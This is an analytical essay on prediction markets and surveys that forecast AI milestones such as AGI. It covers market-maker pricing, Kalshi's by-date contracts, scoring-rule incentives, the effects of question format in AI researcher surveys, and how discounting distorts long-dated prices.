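A market at Carnegie Mellon University had produced similar odd spikes more than a decade earlier. Traders bet on which day the university's new computer science buildings, the Gates and Hillman Centers, would open. Othman and Sandholm (2010) ran this Gates Hillman Prediction Market for almost a year and describe it in *Automated market-making in the large*. It had a separate outcome for each of 365 possible days, and no earlier prediction market had offered a tenth as many. The 169 active traders placed almost 40,000 bets.

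With so many shares, hardly anyone would want to trade the days one by one, so Othman and Sandholm built an interface that let traders bet on a range of days at once. *Automated Market Making* (2012), a doctoral thesis that analyzes the results, describes the market as successful at predicting the opening date. Prices reacted to official announcements about the opening and also anticipated them.

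A market this finely divided can't depend on finding a buyer and a seller for each day. It used an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to trade every share. The program followed the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson invented. If traders hold qᵢ shares in outcome i, the rule sets the price of that outcome at

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / Σⱼ e^(qⱼ/b)

The prices always add up to $1, and buying one outcome raises its price and lowers all the others. The operator chooses the constant b in advance. With a larger b, a bet of a given size moves prices less.

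The rule is closely related to the logarithmic score. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) explains that a trader who changes the market's probabilities earns the difference between the new probabilities' score and the old ones' score. Suppose b is $100 and a trader raises the price of one year from 10 to 20 cents by buying about 81 shares for $11.78. The trader makes a profit of 100 × ln(0.20 / 0.10) = $69.31 if that year is correct and loses the $11.78 otherwise. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) notes that a trader who thinks only about the current bet and doesn't mind risk keeps buying until the price equals their own probability. Such a market therefore pays traders for improving the shared forecast of each year's probability.

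The operator usually pays for this improvement. If all n outcomes start at the same price, the most the operator can lose is b × ln n. With b at $100, that is $69 for a yes/no contract, $318 for 24 yearly shares and $590 for 365 daily ones. Asking for an exact date costs more than asking about a deadline, but the cost grows slowly as the dates become finer.

Othman and Sandholm found two flaws in the market maker. The first, which they called spikiness, was that single days could have prices far above those of the days around them. Under the market maker's pricing formula, with b at $100 and 365 equally likely days, each share costs about 0.27 cents, and a bet of 55 cents triples one day's price. The same bet would move a yes/no contract only from 50 cents to 50.3 cents. Traders also have little reason to remove the spike, because one who knew that the day was no more likely than any other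 could expect to earn only about 25 cents by bringing its price back down. A reader of such a market therefore learns more from the total for a month than from the price of a single day.

The other flaw is that liquidity, the ease with which people can trade without moving the price, stays fixed however much people trade. Othman, Sandholm and colleagues, in *A Practical Liquidity-Sensitive Automated Market Maker*, observe that the 1,000,001st dollar moves the price as much as the first. Prices should become harder to move as a market absorbs more information, just as the thousandth toss of a coin should change our opinion of the coin less than the first. The operator has to choose b before knowing how many people will trade. If b is too low, prices jump after every bet, and if it is too high, they hardly respond even to large bets. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets*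 (2025) adds that b fixes the worst-case loss.

Othman and colleagues propose making b grow in proportion to the number of shares that traders hold. They also prove that no market maker can simultaneously keep its prices adding up to exactly $1, charge the same total for a trade whether it is made all at once or in pieces, and adjust its liquidity to the volume of trading. Their version gives up the first property. If b is α times the number of shares held, the prices can add up to as much as 1 + αn ln n dollars. With n = 24 yearly shares and α = 0.001, the maximum is about $1.08. Readers could no longer treat each price as an exact probability, but the operator could make a profit.

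According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), the prediction markets with substantial trading now use order books, in which traders' own offers set the prices. An order book needs no subsidy, but it works badly when few people are trading. A market with a separate share for each year divides its traders among many shares, so the less popular years may have hardly any offers.

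An open-ended question is also a problem for automated market makers, because Hanson's rule doesn't limit the operator's loss when there is a separate share for every future year without end. *Automated Market Makers That Enable New Settings* (Othman and Sandholm, 2012) presents a market maker that can handle infinitely many outcomes. The operator gives every outcome a starting probability and sets aside a fixed sum of money. The program charges each trader just enough to keep the operator's expected utility constant, using a utility function that falls to minus infinity as the money runs out, so it never accepts a bet that could lose more than the fixed sum. A simpler solution is to put all the distant years into one share, as "AGI When?" does with 2049, but then traders can't bet on which of those years the milestone will arrive in, or on whether it ever will.

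## What does a by-date contract reward?

A by-date contract needs no special rule for the distant future, because nothing that happens after its deadline affects the payout. It pays the same whether the milestone arrives one day late or never, and the same whether it arrives years early or just before the deadline.

Each platform sets its own exact cutoff. GJ Open, a public forecasting site, treats "before 31 December" as lasting until one second before midnight Pacific Time on 31 December itself, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. If the deadline were 31 December 2029, a company in London could make its announcement at 7 a.m. on 1 January 2030 and still be in time.

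### What a trader gains by knowing the schedule

Suppose a company has built a model that will certainly reach some milestone when it comes out, and traders think the release is equally likely on any day in December or January. A contract with a deadline of 31 December is worth 50 cents, because 31 of the 62 days fall before the deadline. If traders then learn that the release has slipped by two weeks, 17 of the 62 days now fall in December, and the contract drops to 27 cents. A contract with a deadline a year later stays at $1.

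In general, when every possible arrival date moves back by a time δ, a by-date contract with deadline d loses

F(d) − F(d − δ)

This is the probability that traders had placed on the milestone arriving in the last δ before the deadline. News of a two-week delay is therefore very valuable if traders expect the milestone around the deadline, and close to worthless if they expect it long before or long after.

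The people who know most about AI release dates often work for the companies releasing the models. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI*, an article in the technology publication The Information, that firms are trying to stop employees from betting on confidential information. Bets on what was then OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million. An employee who knows the launch date can make money on a by-date contract without any view on how good the model is or where AI is heading.

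Traders earn much less from knowledge about years after the deadline. If one trader is certain that a milestone will arrive in 2036 and another is certain that it will never arrive, both can buy No on a 2030 deadline and make the same profit. If no contract on the platform has a deadline after 2031, the first trader cannot bet on the milestone arriving in 2036.

Combining contracts with several deadlines makes the payout fall in steps rather than all at once. A trader who buys one Yes for each of the deadlines 1 January 2029, 2030 and 2031 receives $3 if the milestone arrives before 2029, $2 if it arrives during 2029 and $1 if it arrives during 2030. Similarly, GJ Open adopted a special scoring rule for questions that offer a choice of date ranges. The rule gives some credit for a near miss, whereas its usual score ignores the order of the answers.

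### Kalshi's ladder on an AGI announcement

Kalshi has listed contracts with successive deadlines on whether any company will announce that it has achieved AGI. The prices below are as of 28 March 2026 and come from PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a page that copies Kalshi's odds.

| Contract | Displayed price |
|---|---|
| Before 1 April 2028 | 51¢ |
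| Before 1 July 2028 | 48¢ |
| Before 1 January 2029 | 56¢ |
| Before 1 January 2030 | 57¢ |
| Before 1 January 2031 | 62¢ |

PredictMarketCap describes these figures as probabilities, but they can't all be, since a later deadline can't have a lower chance. The chances and hazards below leave out the July contract. Hazards for periods other than a year are converted to yearly rates.

| Period | Chance of an announcement | Hazard per year |
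|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2026 to 31 March 2028 | 51% | 30% |
| April to December 2028 | 56 − 51 = 5% | 13% |
| 2029 | 57 − 56 = 1% | 2% |
| 2030 | 62 − 57 = 5% | 12% |
| 2031 or later, or never | 100 − 62 = 38% | unknown |

Read literally, the table means that if no company has announced AGI by the end of 2028, an announcement is very unlikely in 2029 and five times as likely in 2030. It is hard to see why anyone would believe this. The difference between the two years would disappear if the contract for 1 January 2030 had cost 59 cents instead of 57. Each year would then have had a 3% chance of an announcement and a hazard of about 7%.

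The higher hazard in the first two years is more robust. Between April 2028 and the end of 2030, the hazard averages 9% a year. If the prices at both ends of that period could each be off by two cents, it lies between 6% and 12%, still far below 30%. Traders may think that a company inclined to make such an announcement will make it soon. The later contracts may also be priced too low, because money spent on them can be locked up for years.

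### The apparent contradiction of 8 June 2026

Copies of the Kalshi listing from 8 June 2026 showed a similar reversal between two later deadlines. The displayed price was 72 cents for "before 2030" and 69 cents for "before 2031", which would imply a chance of minus 3% that the milestone arrives during 2030.

On that day, buying Yes on the later deadline and No on the earlier one cost 73 + 32 = 105 cents, more than the pair's guaranteed payout of 100 cents, so there was no riskless profit. At the displayed prices, the pair would have cost only 69 + 28 = 97 cents, but a displayed price isn't necessarily one at which anyone will sell.

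The pair costs 105 cents and pays 200 cents if the announcement comes during 2030 and 100 cents otherwise, so the buyer is in effect paying 5 cents for a chance at an extra dollar. Anyone who gives 2030 more than a 5% chance should expect a profit before fees. However, a trader who puts the chance at 10% expects to earn only 5 cents on the 105, and may have to wait four and a half years for it. That is a return of about 1% a year, so it isn't surprising that nobody had corrected the prices.

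These quotes are compatible with sensible beliefs. Because Kalshi pairs Yes and No orders that add up to a dollar, a No price of 32 cents on the earlier deadline means somebody was offering 68 cents for Yes. A trader who put the probability at 68% for "before 2030" and 73% for "before 2031" would have had no reason to take either offer, and neither would one who put both at 70%. So the quotes are consistent with any probability from zero to 5% for 2030 alone, and the minus 3% came from how the page displayed prices.

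The overall price level is easier to interpret than the gaps between contracts. In June somebody was willing to pay 68 cents for "before 2030", 11 cents more than the displayed price in March. This suggests that at least some traders had become more confident of an announcement by the end of 2029, and a reader could fairly quote a figure of about 70% as of 8 June 2026. A reader could not use the prices to compare 2029 with 2030, or conclude that traders had moved their expectations from one year to the other.

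The 70% also concerns an announcement, and people can dispute what counts as one. A company could build AGI and stay silent, or announce it years too early to impress investors. Traders who expected a premature announcement would buy Yes even if they thought real AGI was decades away.

### Why a record can fill up with Yes answers

A by-date question can resolve Yes early but normally can't resolve No until its deadline, so Yes resolutions come first among long questions.

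If a platform opens 100 separate questions, each with a ten-year deadline and a 50% chance of Yes, and the hazard stays the same every year, about 29 will have resolved Yes after five years and none will have resolved No. At that point, a forecaster who correctly gave every question 50% will seem to have badly underestimated the pace of events, and one who recklessly gave them all 95% will seem almost perfect. Their average squared errors on the resolved questions will be 0.25 and 0.0025. At the ten-year deadline, about 50 questions will resolve No together. The first forecaster's average error will stay at 0.25, and the second's will rise to about 0.45.

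A real platform has questions with many different deadlines, so its record will include some No answers from the start. But among questions with distant deadlines, the resolved ones will still be skewed toward Yes. In 2026, for example, the resolved AI questions with a 2030 deadline would include the milestones that had arrived quickly and none of those that were going to miss the deadline. Forecasters may always underestimate AI progress, but these questions would give that impression even if the forecasts had been perfect.

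The simplest correction is to count a question only after its original deadline, even if it resolved years earlier. None of the 2030 questions would then count until 2030. Unlike a single ten-year contract, a date ladder can be checked earlier. If the ladders for the 100 imaginary questions gave an average chance of 29% for arrival within five years, and 29 milestones have arrived by then, the forecasts are doing well so far.

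A year-of-arrival question with no closing date can produce the same skew, because the record will leave out milestones that never arrive.

### How early resolution can reward a false forecast

The asymmetry can also affect what forecasters report if a platform averages their scores over time. Platforms have good reasons to average. Metaculus thinks scoring a single prediction works well when everyone forecasts at the same moment, but its questions stay open for months or years and people join when they like. In *New scoring system* (2016), Metaculus announced that it would reward forecasters for being right for as much of the time as possible, so that nobody could do well just by predicting at the end.

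Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that the score isn't proper if the average covers only the days until the question resolves. They studied the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No), so lower is better. In their example, a question is scheduled to stay open for a year. The event has a 10% chance of happening, and if it happens, it will be at the end of the second week. A forecaster reports some probability p for the first two weeks and, if nothing has happened by then, switches to zero.

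If the event happens, the question closes after two weeks and those weeks make up the entire average. If it doesn't, they make up only 2 of 52 weeks. The expected penalty is

0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

This is smallest when p is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or about 74%. A forecaster who honestly reports 10% has an expected penalty of 0.081, and one who claims 74% has an expected penalty of 0.026. Exaggerating lowers the expected penalty because missing an early Yes brings a very large penalty, while the penalty for a false alarm is averaged with 50 weeks of correct zeros.

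If the true chance is t and the early period is a fraction i of the question's scheduled life, the best report is

t / (t + (1 − t) × i)

This equals t only when i is 1, and it approaches 100% as i shrinks. Sempere and Lawsen also give the example of an event that has a 1% chance of happening and could only happen on the first day of a two-year question. They print a best report of 99.86%, but their calculation has a 1 where it should have 0.01. The formula actually gives about 88%, which is still far above 1%.

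Few AI milestones could arrive only in the first two weeks after a question opens. The next table applies the same reasoning to an invented four-year question with a steady hazard of about 16% a year, which makes Yes and No equally likely at the start. If the milestone arrives, the question closes at the end of that year.

| Year | Honest forecast at the start of the year | Report with the best expected score |
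|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 70% |
| 2028 | 41% | 51% |
| 2029 | 29% | 33% |
| 2030 | 16% | 16% |

The incentive to exaggerate is strongest at the beginning and disappears by the last year. A reader who took these reports at face value would think the forecasters had lost confidence very quickly, even though an honest forecast would have fallen much less.

It is hard to know how often forecasters respond to this incentive. Sempere and Lawsen point to a GJ Open question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021. They thought the consensus was far too high at first, which is what this incentive would produce. But this is only one question, and nobody knows what the right starting probability was. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anyone exaggerated deliberately. Forecasters may have learned from their scores that high early probabilities did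 well, or those who already tended to forecast that way may have risen up the rankings.

Good Judgment, the company behind GJ Open, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw and had raised it during an earlier forecasting program at IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, but the other participants voted against changing the rule. The company's in-house platform for its best forecasters uses a proper score. Under the rules still posted on GJ Open's public site in August 2023, questions about events "before" a date generally close as soon as the event happens, and the site multiplies a forecaster's average advantage over the crowd by the percentage of possible days on which they had a forecast. If "possible days" means the days until the question closed, the incentive remained.

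### How the platforms can repair the score

As a remedy, Sempere and Lawsen propose always dividing by the question's scheduled length. A question that resolves after two weeks of a planned year then counts for 2/52 of its full weight. In their example, the honest forecaster's expected penalty becomes 0.0035 and the exaggerator's becomes 0.019, so honest forecasting is again the better strategy.

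Metaculus does this by giving everyone a score of zero for the time between an early resolution and the scheduled close. It explains the rule with the question of whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. Without the zeros, forecasters could start near 100%, because only a Yes can come early, and lower their forecasts as the deadline approached. With them, each day works like a separate question whose weight the platform has fixed in advance. (Metaculus calls its remedy "score truncation", while Sempere and Lawsen use "truncate" for the mistake, which can confuse anyone who reads both.)

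The disadvantage is that people who correctly predict an early arrival get a small reward. Someone who holds an 80% forecast on a question that resolves Yes gets a baseline score of +68. If the milestone arrives after one year of a four-year question, the remaining three years count as zeros and reduce the score to +17. New users complain about this often enough that Metaculus has a help entry titled "Why did I get a small score when I was right?"

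A platform can also avoid the problem by scoring only the forecast that stands at a time chosen beforehand, which Metaculus calls a spot score. Or it can keep the question open until its deadline even if the milestone arrives early. GJ Open generally does this when it asks about a situation "as of" a date instead of "before" it. Asking whether an AI will have reached a milestone as of 1 January 2030 would keep the question open for the same length of time whatever the outcome, though forecasters would have to remember to raise their forecasts to 100% after an early arrival.

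Traders on an exchange such as Kalshi don't face this incentive, since a Yes share pays a dollar however long its owner has held it. But like forecasters, they can be rewarded soon for a correct Yes and usually have to wait for a correct No. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster in the top 1% on the forecasting site CSET-Foretell, who was commenting on whether the American government would file an antitrust lawsuit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook between January 2021 and January 2025. The forecaster said that a Yes would bring a lot of points, while a No would probably come only after years, when they would no longer care about their predictions on the site. Better averaging wouldn't have helped, because the points for a No would still have arrived in 2025.

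## Do people give different forecasts under the two formats?

In surveys of AI experts, those who estimated probabilities for stated years have expected AI later than those who named the years themselves. The format should not change the forecast, because both kinds of answer describe points on the same curve F. Someone who thinks a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by 2045 should answer "50%" when asked how likely it is to arrive by then, and "2045" when asked when the chance reaches 50%.

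### Asking AI researchers for years or for probabilities

The research group AI Impacts (2022) used both formats in a questionnaire it sent to machine-learning researchers. The questionnaire asks about high-level machine intelligence, which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. One version asks how many years it will take until the probability that such machines exist reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other asks how likely they are to exist in 10, 20 and 40 years.

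*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first survey in the series, which 352 researchers answered in 2016. The format affected the answers to every forecasting question, as it had in pilot studies. After adjustment for gender, citations, seniority and region, people who named years put the 50% point about 29% sooner than people who gave probabilities for set dates (p = 0.044). Region had a larger effect, with researchers whose first degree was from North America giving waits almost three times as long as those whose first degree was from Asia.

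*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 57% difference between the formats in a similar survey from 2019. Format was the only significant predictor in a model that also included demographic characteristics. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) gives a separate forecast for each format from the 2022 survey, which had 738 participants. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* does the same for the 2023 survey, which had 2,778. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues randomly assigned each participant in the 2023 survey to one format throughout, so the gap is unlikely to come from differences between the two groups.

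| Survey | Wait until a 50% chance, people naming years | Wait until a 50% chance, people giving probabilities | How much shorter the first is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | | | 29% |
| 2019 | | | 57% |
| 2022 | 29 years | 46 years | 37% |
| 2023 | 17 years | 34 years | 50% |

The first two percentages come from regressions and the last two from comparing combined forecasts, so the column doesn't show a trend. The gap was 17 years in both 2022 and 2023, because both groups shortened their forecasts by 12 years.

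These combined forecasts depend on curves that the researchers fitted to each person's three answers, but the gap also appears in the raw answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answers for 2023. For people who named years, the medians were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for a 50% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance. The next table joins those three points with straight lines and compares them with the other group's answers.

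| Years after the survey | Chance implied by people naming years | Chance stated by people giving probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 23% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | about 77% | 50% |

The effect also appears when the question is about a single job. In the 2023 survey, respondents who gave a probability that AI could do the job of a retail salesperson by 2043 had a median answer of 50%. Among those who instead named the year with a 50% chance, only about 15% chose 2043 or later.

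AI Impacts published its latest edition in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, the analysis covers 1,580 researchers, and the date with a 50% chance has moved from 2047 to 2042. Portfolio gives only one forecast for the whole sample, so it is unclear from the article whether the gap between the formats has narrowed.

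The same edition shows a much larger effect of wording. Researchers asked when machines could do every *occupation* gave a date of 2098, 56 years later than those asked about every *task*. In 2016 the waits were 122 years for occupations and 45 for tasks. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too. But the questions also differed in that only the one about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the one about occupations followed questions on particular jobs. Readers rarely see the later date. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that quoted either forecast, six of which gave only the one for tasks.

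A 2022 forecasting tournament provides a weaker comparison. Rose Hadshar, writing with FRI, reports that superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, and 74.8% by 2100. A straight line between those points reaches 50% in about 2077. When asked what year an advanced AI system would arrive, they gave a median of 2060. As in the surveys, asking for a year produced the earlier date, but that question had its own definition, including a two-hour Turing test and an Atari game, so the definitions could account for the whole difference. In a follow-up survey that defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, lower than the 20.5% they gave for 2050 in the Bostrom question.

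Nobody knows which format produces better forecasts. Grace and colleagues acknowledged this in 2017 and averaged the two, and later surveys also combined them. The widely quoted 2047 from the 2023 survey therefore combines one group's forecast of 2040 with another's of 2057. Respondents also answered questions about dozens of narrower tasks in both formats, which could eventually help show which format is more accurate. However, the format that draws earlier answers will look better whenever the whole field has been too pessimistic about the pace of progress, so a fair test needs tasks that arrived late as well as early.

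### Two possible causes

People may pay too little attention to the length of the period a question covers. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe an experiment by the psychologist Barbara Mellers on whether the Assad government in Syria would fall. Ordinary forecasters gave it a 40% chance of falling within three months, and a separate group gave it a 41% chance of falling within six. Together, those answers imply that if the government survived the first three months, it would have less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three. Superforecasters said 15% and 24%, which implies a much more plausible 11% for the second period.

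Forecasters with this habit would make a date ladder too flat, giving probabilities that are too high for early deadlines and too low for late ones. That doesn't match the AI surveys very well. The researchers who gave probabilities had lower forecasts than the others at both 10 and 40 years, but the habit should have made their forecasts higher at 10 years.

People may also treat the possibility of "never" differently under the two formats. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a milestone will never arrive can't name a year by which its probability reaches 90%. A few people apparently responded by entering enormous numbers. In 2023 the mean answer for the 90% point was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50. Others may have answered as if arrival were certain. If so, allowing a 20% chance of never would reduce their implied 50% at 20 years to 40%, and their 77% at 40 years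 to about 62%. That would close roughly half of the gap at both dates. This is a guess, since neither version of the question asked for the chance of never.

### An 80% chance of AGI, and then a median of 2050

A question writer can avoid this problem by asking first whether the milestone will arrive at all and then when, assuming it does. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) did this in a survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) from 20 April to 11 May 2026, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The first part asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of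 human labor.

The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Someone who held all of these beliefs would get their overall forecast by multiplying each conditional chance by 0.8.

| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
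| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

Such a person would think it more likely than not that there will be no agreed AGI by 2050. Their overall median is the year when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, which is about 2057 on a straight line between 2050 and 2065. FRI's heading gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", so a reader who misses the condition would place the overall median about seven years too early. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a conditional median of 2047, which implies an overall chance of 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2047.

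The 80% and the 2050 can come from different people, so the panel as a whole may not believe 40%. Here are two invented panels of three people each.

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050 if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Panel 1** | | | |
| Ana | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Ben | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Cara | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| **Panel 2** | | | |
| Dev | 50% | 30% | 15% |
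| Eva | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Finn | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Both panels have a median of 80% in the first column and 50% in the second, which multiply to 40%. But the median overall chance is 30% on Panel 1 and 48% on Panel 2. It is higher on Panel 2 because the person most doubtful about AGI also expects it latest. To get a panel's median overall chance, FRI would have to multiply each person's own answers before combining them. With a complete curve for every panelist, taking the median of the probabilities at each year gives the same result as taking the median of the years at each probability, as Adamczewski observes about the AI Impacts data.

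FRI's question also asks about agreement among panelists, and forecasts of agreement are easy to misread. In an earlier wave, panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that FRI reported these percentages as the probabilities of the three scenarios. Someone could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and still think it had no chance of being the most popular answer. FRI revised its report, and a reader thanked it in the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question doesn't have this flaw, because it asks for the chance that a majority will agree, not the size of the majority.

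In its 2026 survey, FRI also asked how long METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of 2026, and when it would reach eight hours. This horizon is the length of software task, in hours of expert human work, that an AI completes successfully 80% of the time. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Eight hours if that pace continued | Median year given for eight hours |
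|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | September 2027 | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | September 2027 | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | December 2027 | 2037 |

The third column extends each group's own forecast for 2026 at a constant rate of doubling. Naming a later year doesn't contradict that forecast if the person expects progress to slow. But the public's forecast for the end of 2026 was close to the experts', and its date for eight hours was seven years later. The public probably didn't have a detailed theory of a slowdown starting in 2027. More likely, many people answered the second question without working out what their first answer implied.

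### Checking language models for contradictions

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed asking a language model many related questions and comparing its answers, which can be done before any of the questions resolve. One of their checks uses quantities that can move in only one direction. A sprinting world record can only get faster or stay the same, so a forecast of the record for 2030 should never be slower than the forecast for 2028. GPT-4 sometimes broke this rule. Similarly, a model that gives an AI milestone a higher chance of arriving by 2030 than by 2035 must be wrong about at least one of those chances.

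*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) measures how serious such contradictions are by treating a model's probabilities as prices. The score depends on how much profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. The more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate on questions that had resolved.

Consistency is still a low standard. A model that answered 50% to every deadline question would pass, because it would never give a later date a lower chance than an earlier one. The ordinary forecasters' 40% and 41% for Syria would pass too, even though they make little sense together. To catch that kind of error, a tester has to calculate the hazard between the two deadlines and judge whether it is defensible.

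### Does trading remove these effects?

Survey respondents lose nothing by contradicting someone who received the other format, whereas traders can make money from prices that contradict each other. That may be why Kalshi's AGI contracts offered no riskless profit on 8 June 2026, even though their displayed prices were out of order. A few consistent traders with enough money can also keep a market's prices consistent when other traders are not.

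In *How Psychological Framing Affects Economic Market Prices in the Lab and Field*, Sonnemann, Camerer, Fox and Langer (2013) found an effect of format that persisted when people traded. Psychologists already knew that when people judge a list of N outcomes, their probabilities drift toward 1/N each, so an outcome seems more likely once it is split into several parts. Sonnemann and colleagues looked for the same drift in prices from a two-hour laboratory market, a field experiment lasting several weeks on basketball and World Cup football, and existing data from horse races and from markets on economic statistics. All four showed signs of it. They accept that each result could have some other explanation, but they knew of none that would explain all four.

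For an AI milestone, this would make the forecast depend on which years the market lists. Suppose traders believe there is a 40% chance of arrival in 2030 or later, and prices drift a quarter of the way toward an equal split. In a market with shares for 2027, 2028, 2029 and "2030 or later", the last share would cost 36 cents. If the operator replaced it with ten shares, one for each year from 2030 to 2038 and one for "2039 or later", they would together cost 49 cents. Prices would then imply a later arrival, even though traders' beliefs had not changed.

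Copies of Manifold's "AGI When?" saved in March 2026 show means of 2036 and 2038. Splitting the probability equally across 2026 to 2049 would give a similar mean, 2037.5. This could easily be a coincidence, but it is another reason not to rely on the market's mean.

A by-date contract has only two outcomes, so the drift would be toward 50 cents. This would make contracts with early deadlines too expensive and those with late deadlines too cheap. Neglecting the time period flattens prices in the same way. Kalshi's ladder of 28 March 2026 was very flat, which could reflect this drift as well as a belief that any announcement would come early.

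Riskless trades can't correct this kind of drift within a single market. The prices of the year shares still add up to a dollar and later deadlines cost more than earlier ones, so a trader who notices the error has to risk money on their own forecast about AI. A guaranteed profit is possible only if the same milestone trades in both formats. Suppose "before 2029" costs 40 cents and "before 2030" costs 52 cents, while a separate share for 2029 costs 20 cents instead of the 12 cents implied by the deadline prices. A trader could sell the 2029 share, buy Yes on the later deadline and buy No on the earlier one. This would cost 52 + 60 − 20 = 92 cents and return a dollar no matter when the milestone arrived, or if it never did.

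That trade requires identical resolution criteria and the same currency in both markets. Kalshi's ladder pays dollars for a company's announcement, and Manifold's yearly shares pay play money for a passed Turing test, so traders can't use one to correct the other. An experimenter could test the effect of the format by writing one set of criteria for a milestone, randomly assigning traders to a date ladder or yearly shares, and comparing the two probability curves.

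## What do long waits and possible catastrophe do to the incentives?

A trader who buys No on an impossible event is sure to receive a dollar, but has to wait until the deadline to get it. In the meantime the money could be earning a return somewhere else. If other investments return r a year, a dollar that arrives in T years is worth

D = 1 / (1 + r)^T

today. Buying No makes sense only if it costs less than D, so Yes can cost anything up to 1 − D without giving anyone a reason to push the price down. With r at 5%, that ceiling is 4.8 cents for a one-year contract, 13.6 cents for three years and 38.6 cents for ten. For a contract with a deadline in 2100 it is about 97 cents, so a reader could learn almost nothing from the price.

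Most AI milestones are uncertain, not impossible, and then the wait discourages both sides. To someone who gives the milestone a probability p, Yes is worth pD today and No is worth (1 − p)D. The pair is worth only D, yet the two buyers together have to put up a dollar. They will do so only if they disagree enough. If an optimist believes p₁ and a pessimist believes p₂, some price suits both of them only if

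p₁ − p₂ > (1 + r)^T − 1

| Years to the deadline | Ceiling for an impossible Yes | Disagreement needed for a trade | Ceiling if the platform pays 3.5% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8¢ | 5 points | 1.4¢ |
| 3 | 13.6¢ | 16 points | 4.2¢ |
| 10 | 38.6¢ | 63 points | 13.4¢ |

On a ten-year contract, someone who puts the probability at 85% could trade with someone who puts it at 20%, but someone at 70% could not trade with that person. Only people with extreme opinions would set the price. This assumes that both traders hold their shares until the contract ends. A trader who expects the price to rise next month can buy now and sell then, so the deadline matters much less to them.

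### How much waiting distorts real prices

Polymarket, a large prediction market that runs on cryptocurrency, had a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) reports that No cost around 96 cents for months, which offered buyers a return of about 4.2%. Anyone who read the price of Yes as a probability would have put the chance of his return at 4%. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) puts the total wagered at $3.3 million.

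Such prices can also move when nothing about the event has changed. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* describes a contract on whether Kamala Harris would win Kentucky, an outcome the post gives a 0.1% chance. The price of Yes rose from 0.3 cents in late October to about 1.5 cents on election day because people holding No badly needed cash for other election bets. A fivefold rise in the price of an unlikely AI milestone may likewise happen because traders want their money back.

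Gebele and Matthes studied Polymarket contracts in which one side had cost at least 90 cents for seven days in a row. These favorites won more often than their prices implied, and the gap grew by about 1.7 cents for every extra 100 days of waiting. Correcting the prices for the wait reduced this growth by 48% to 88%. The upper figure probably overstates the effect of the wait, because it is calculated by assuming that traders demand a return of 6.9% a year, and some of that return may be payment for real doubt about the outcome. The sample also leaves out contracts whose prices later reversed sharply, which makes the remaining favorites look more underpriced than they were.

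*Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013), an older study of a different exchange, Intrade, found the same pattern. Contracts on likely events were priced too low and those on unlikely events too high, mainly when the event was far off. For contracts with more than 100 days left, prices of 20 and 80 cents were off by between 4.7 and 10.9 percentage points.

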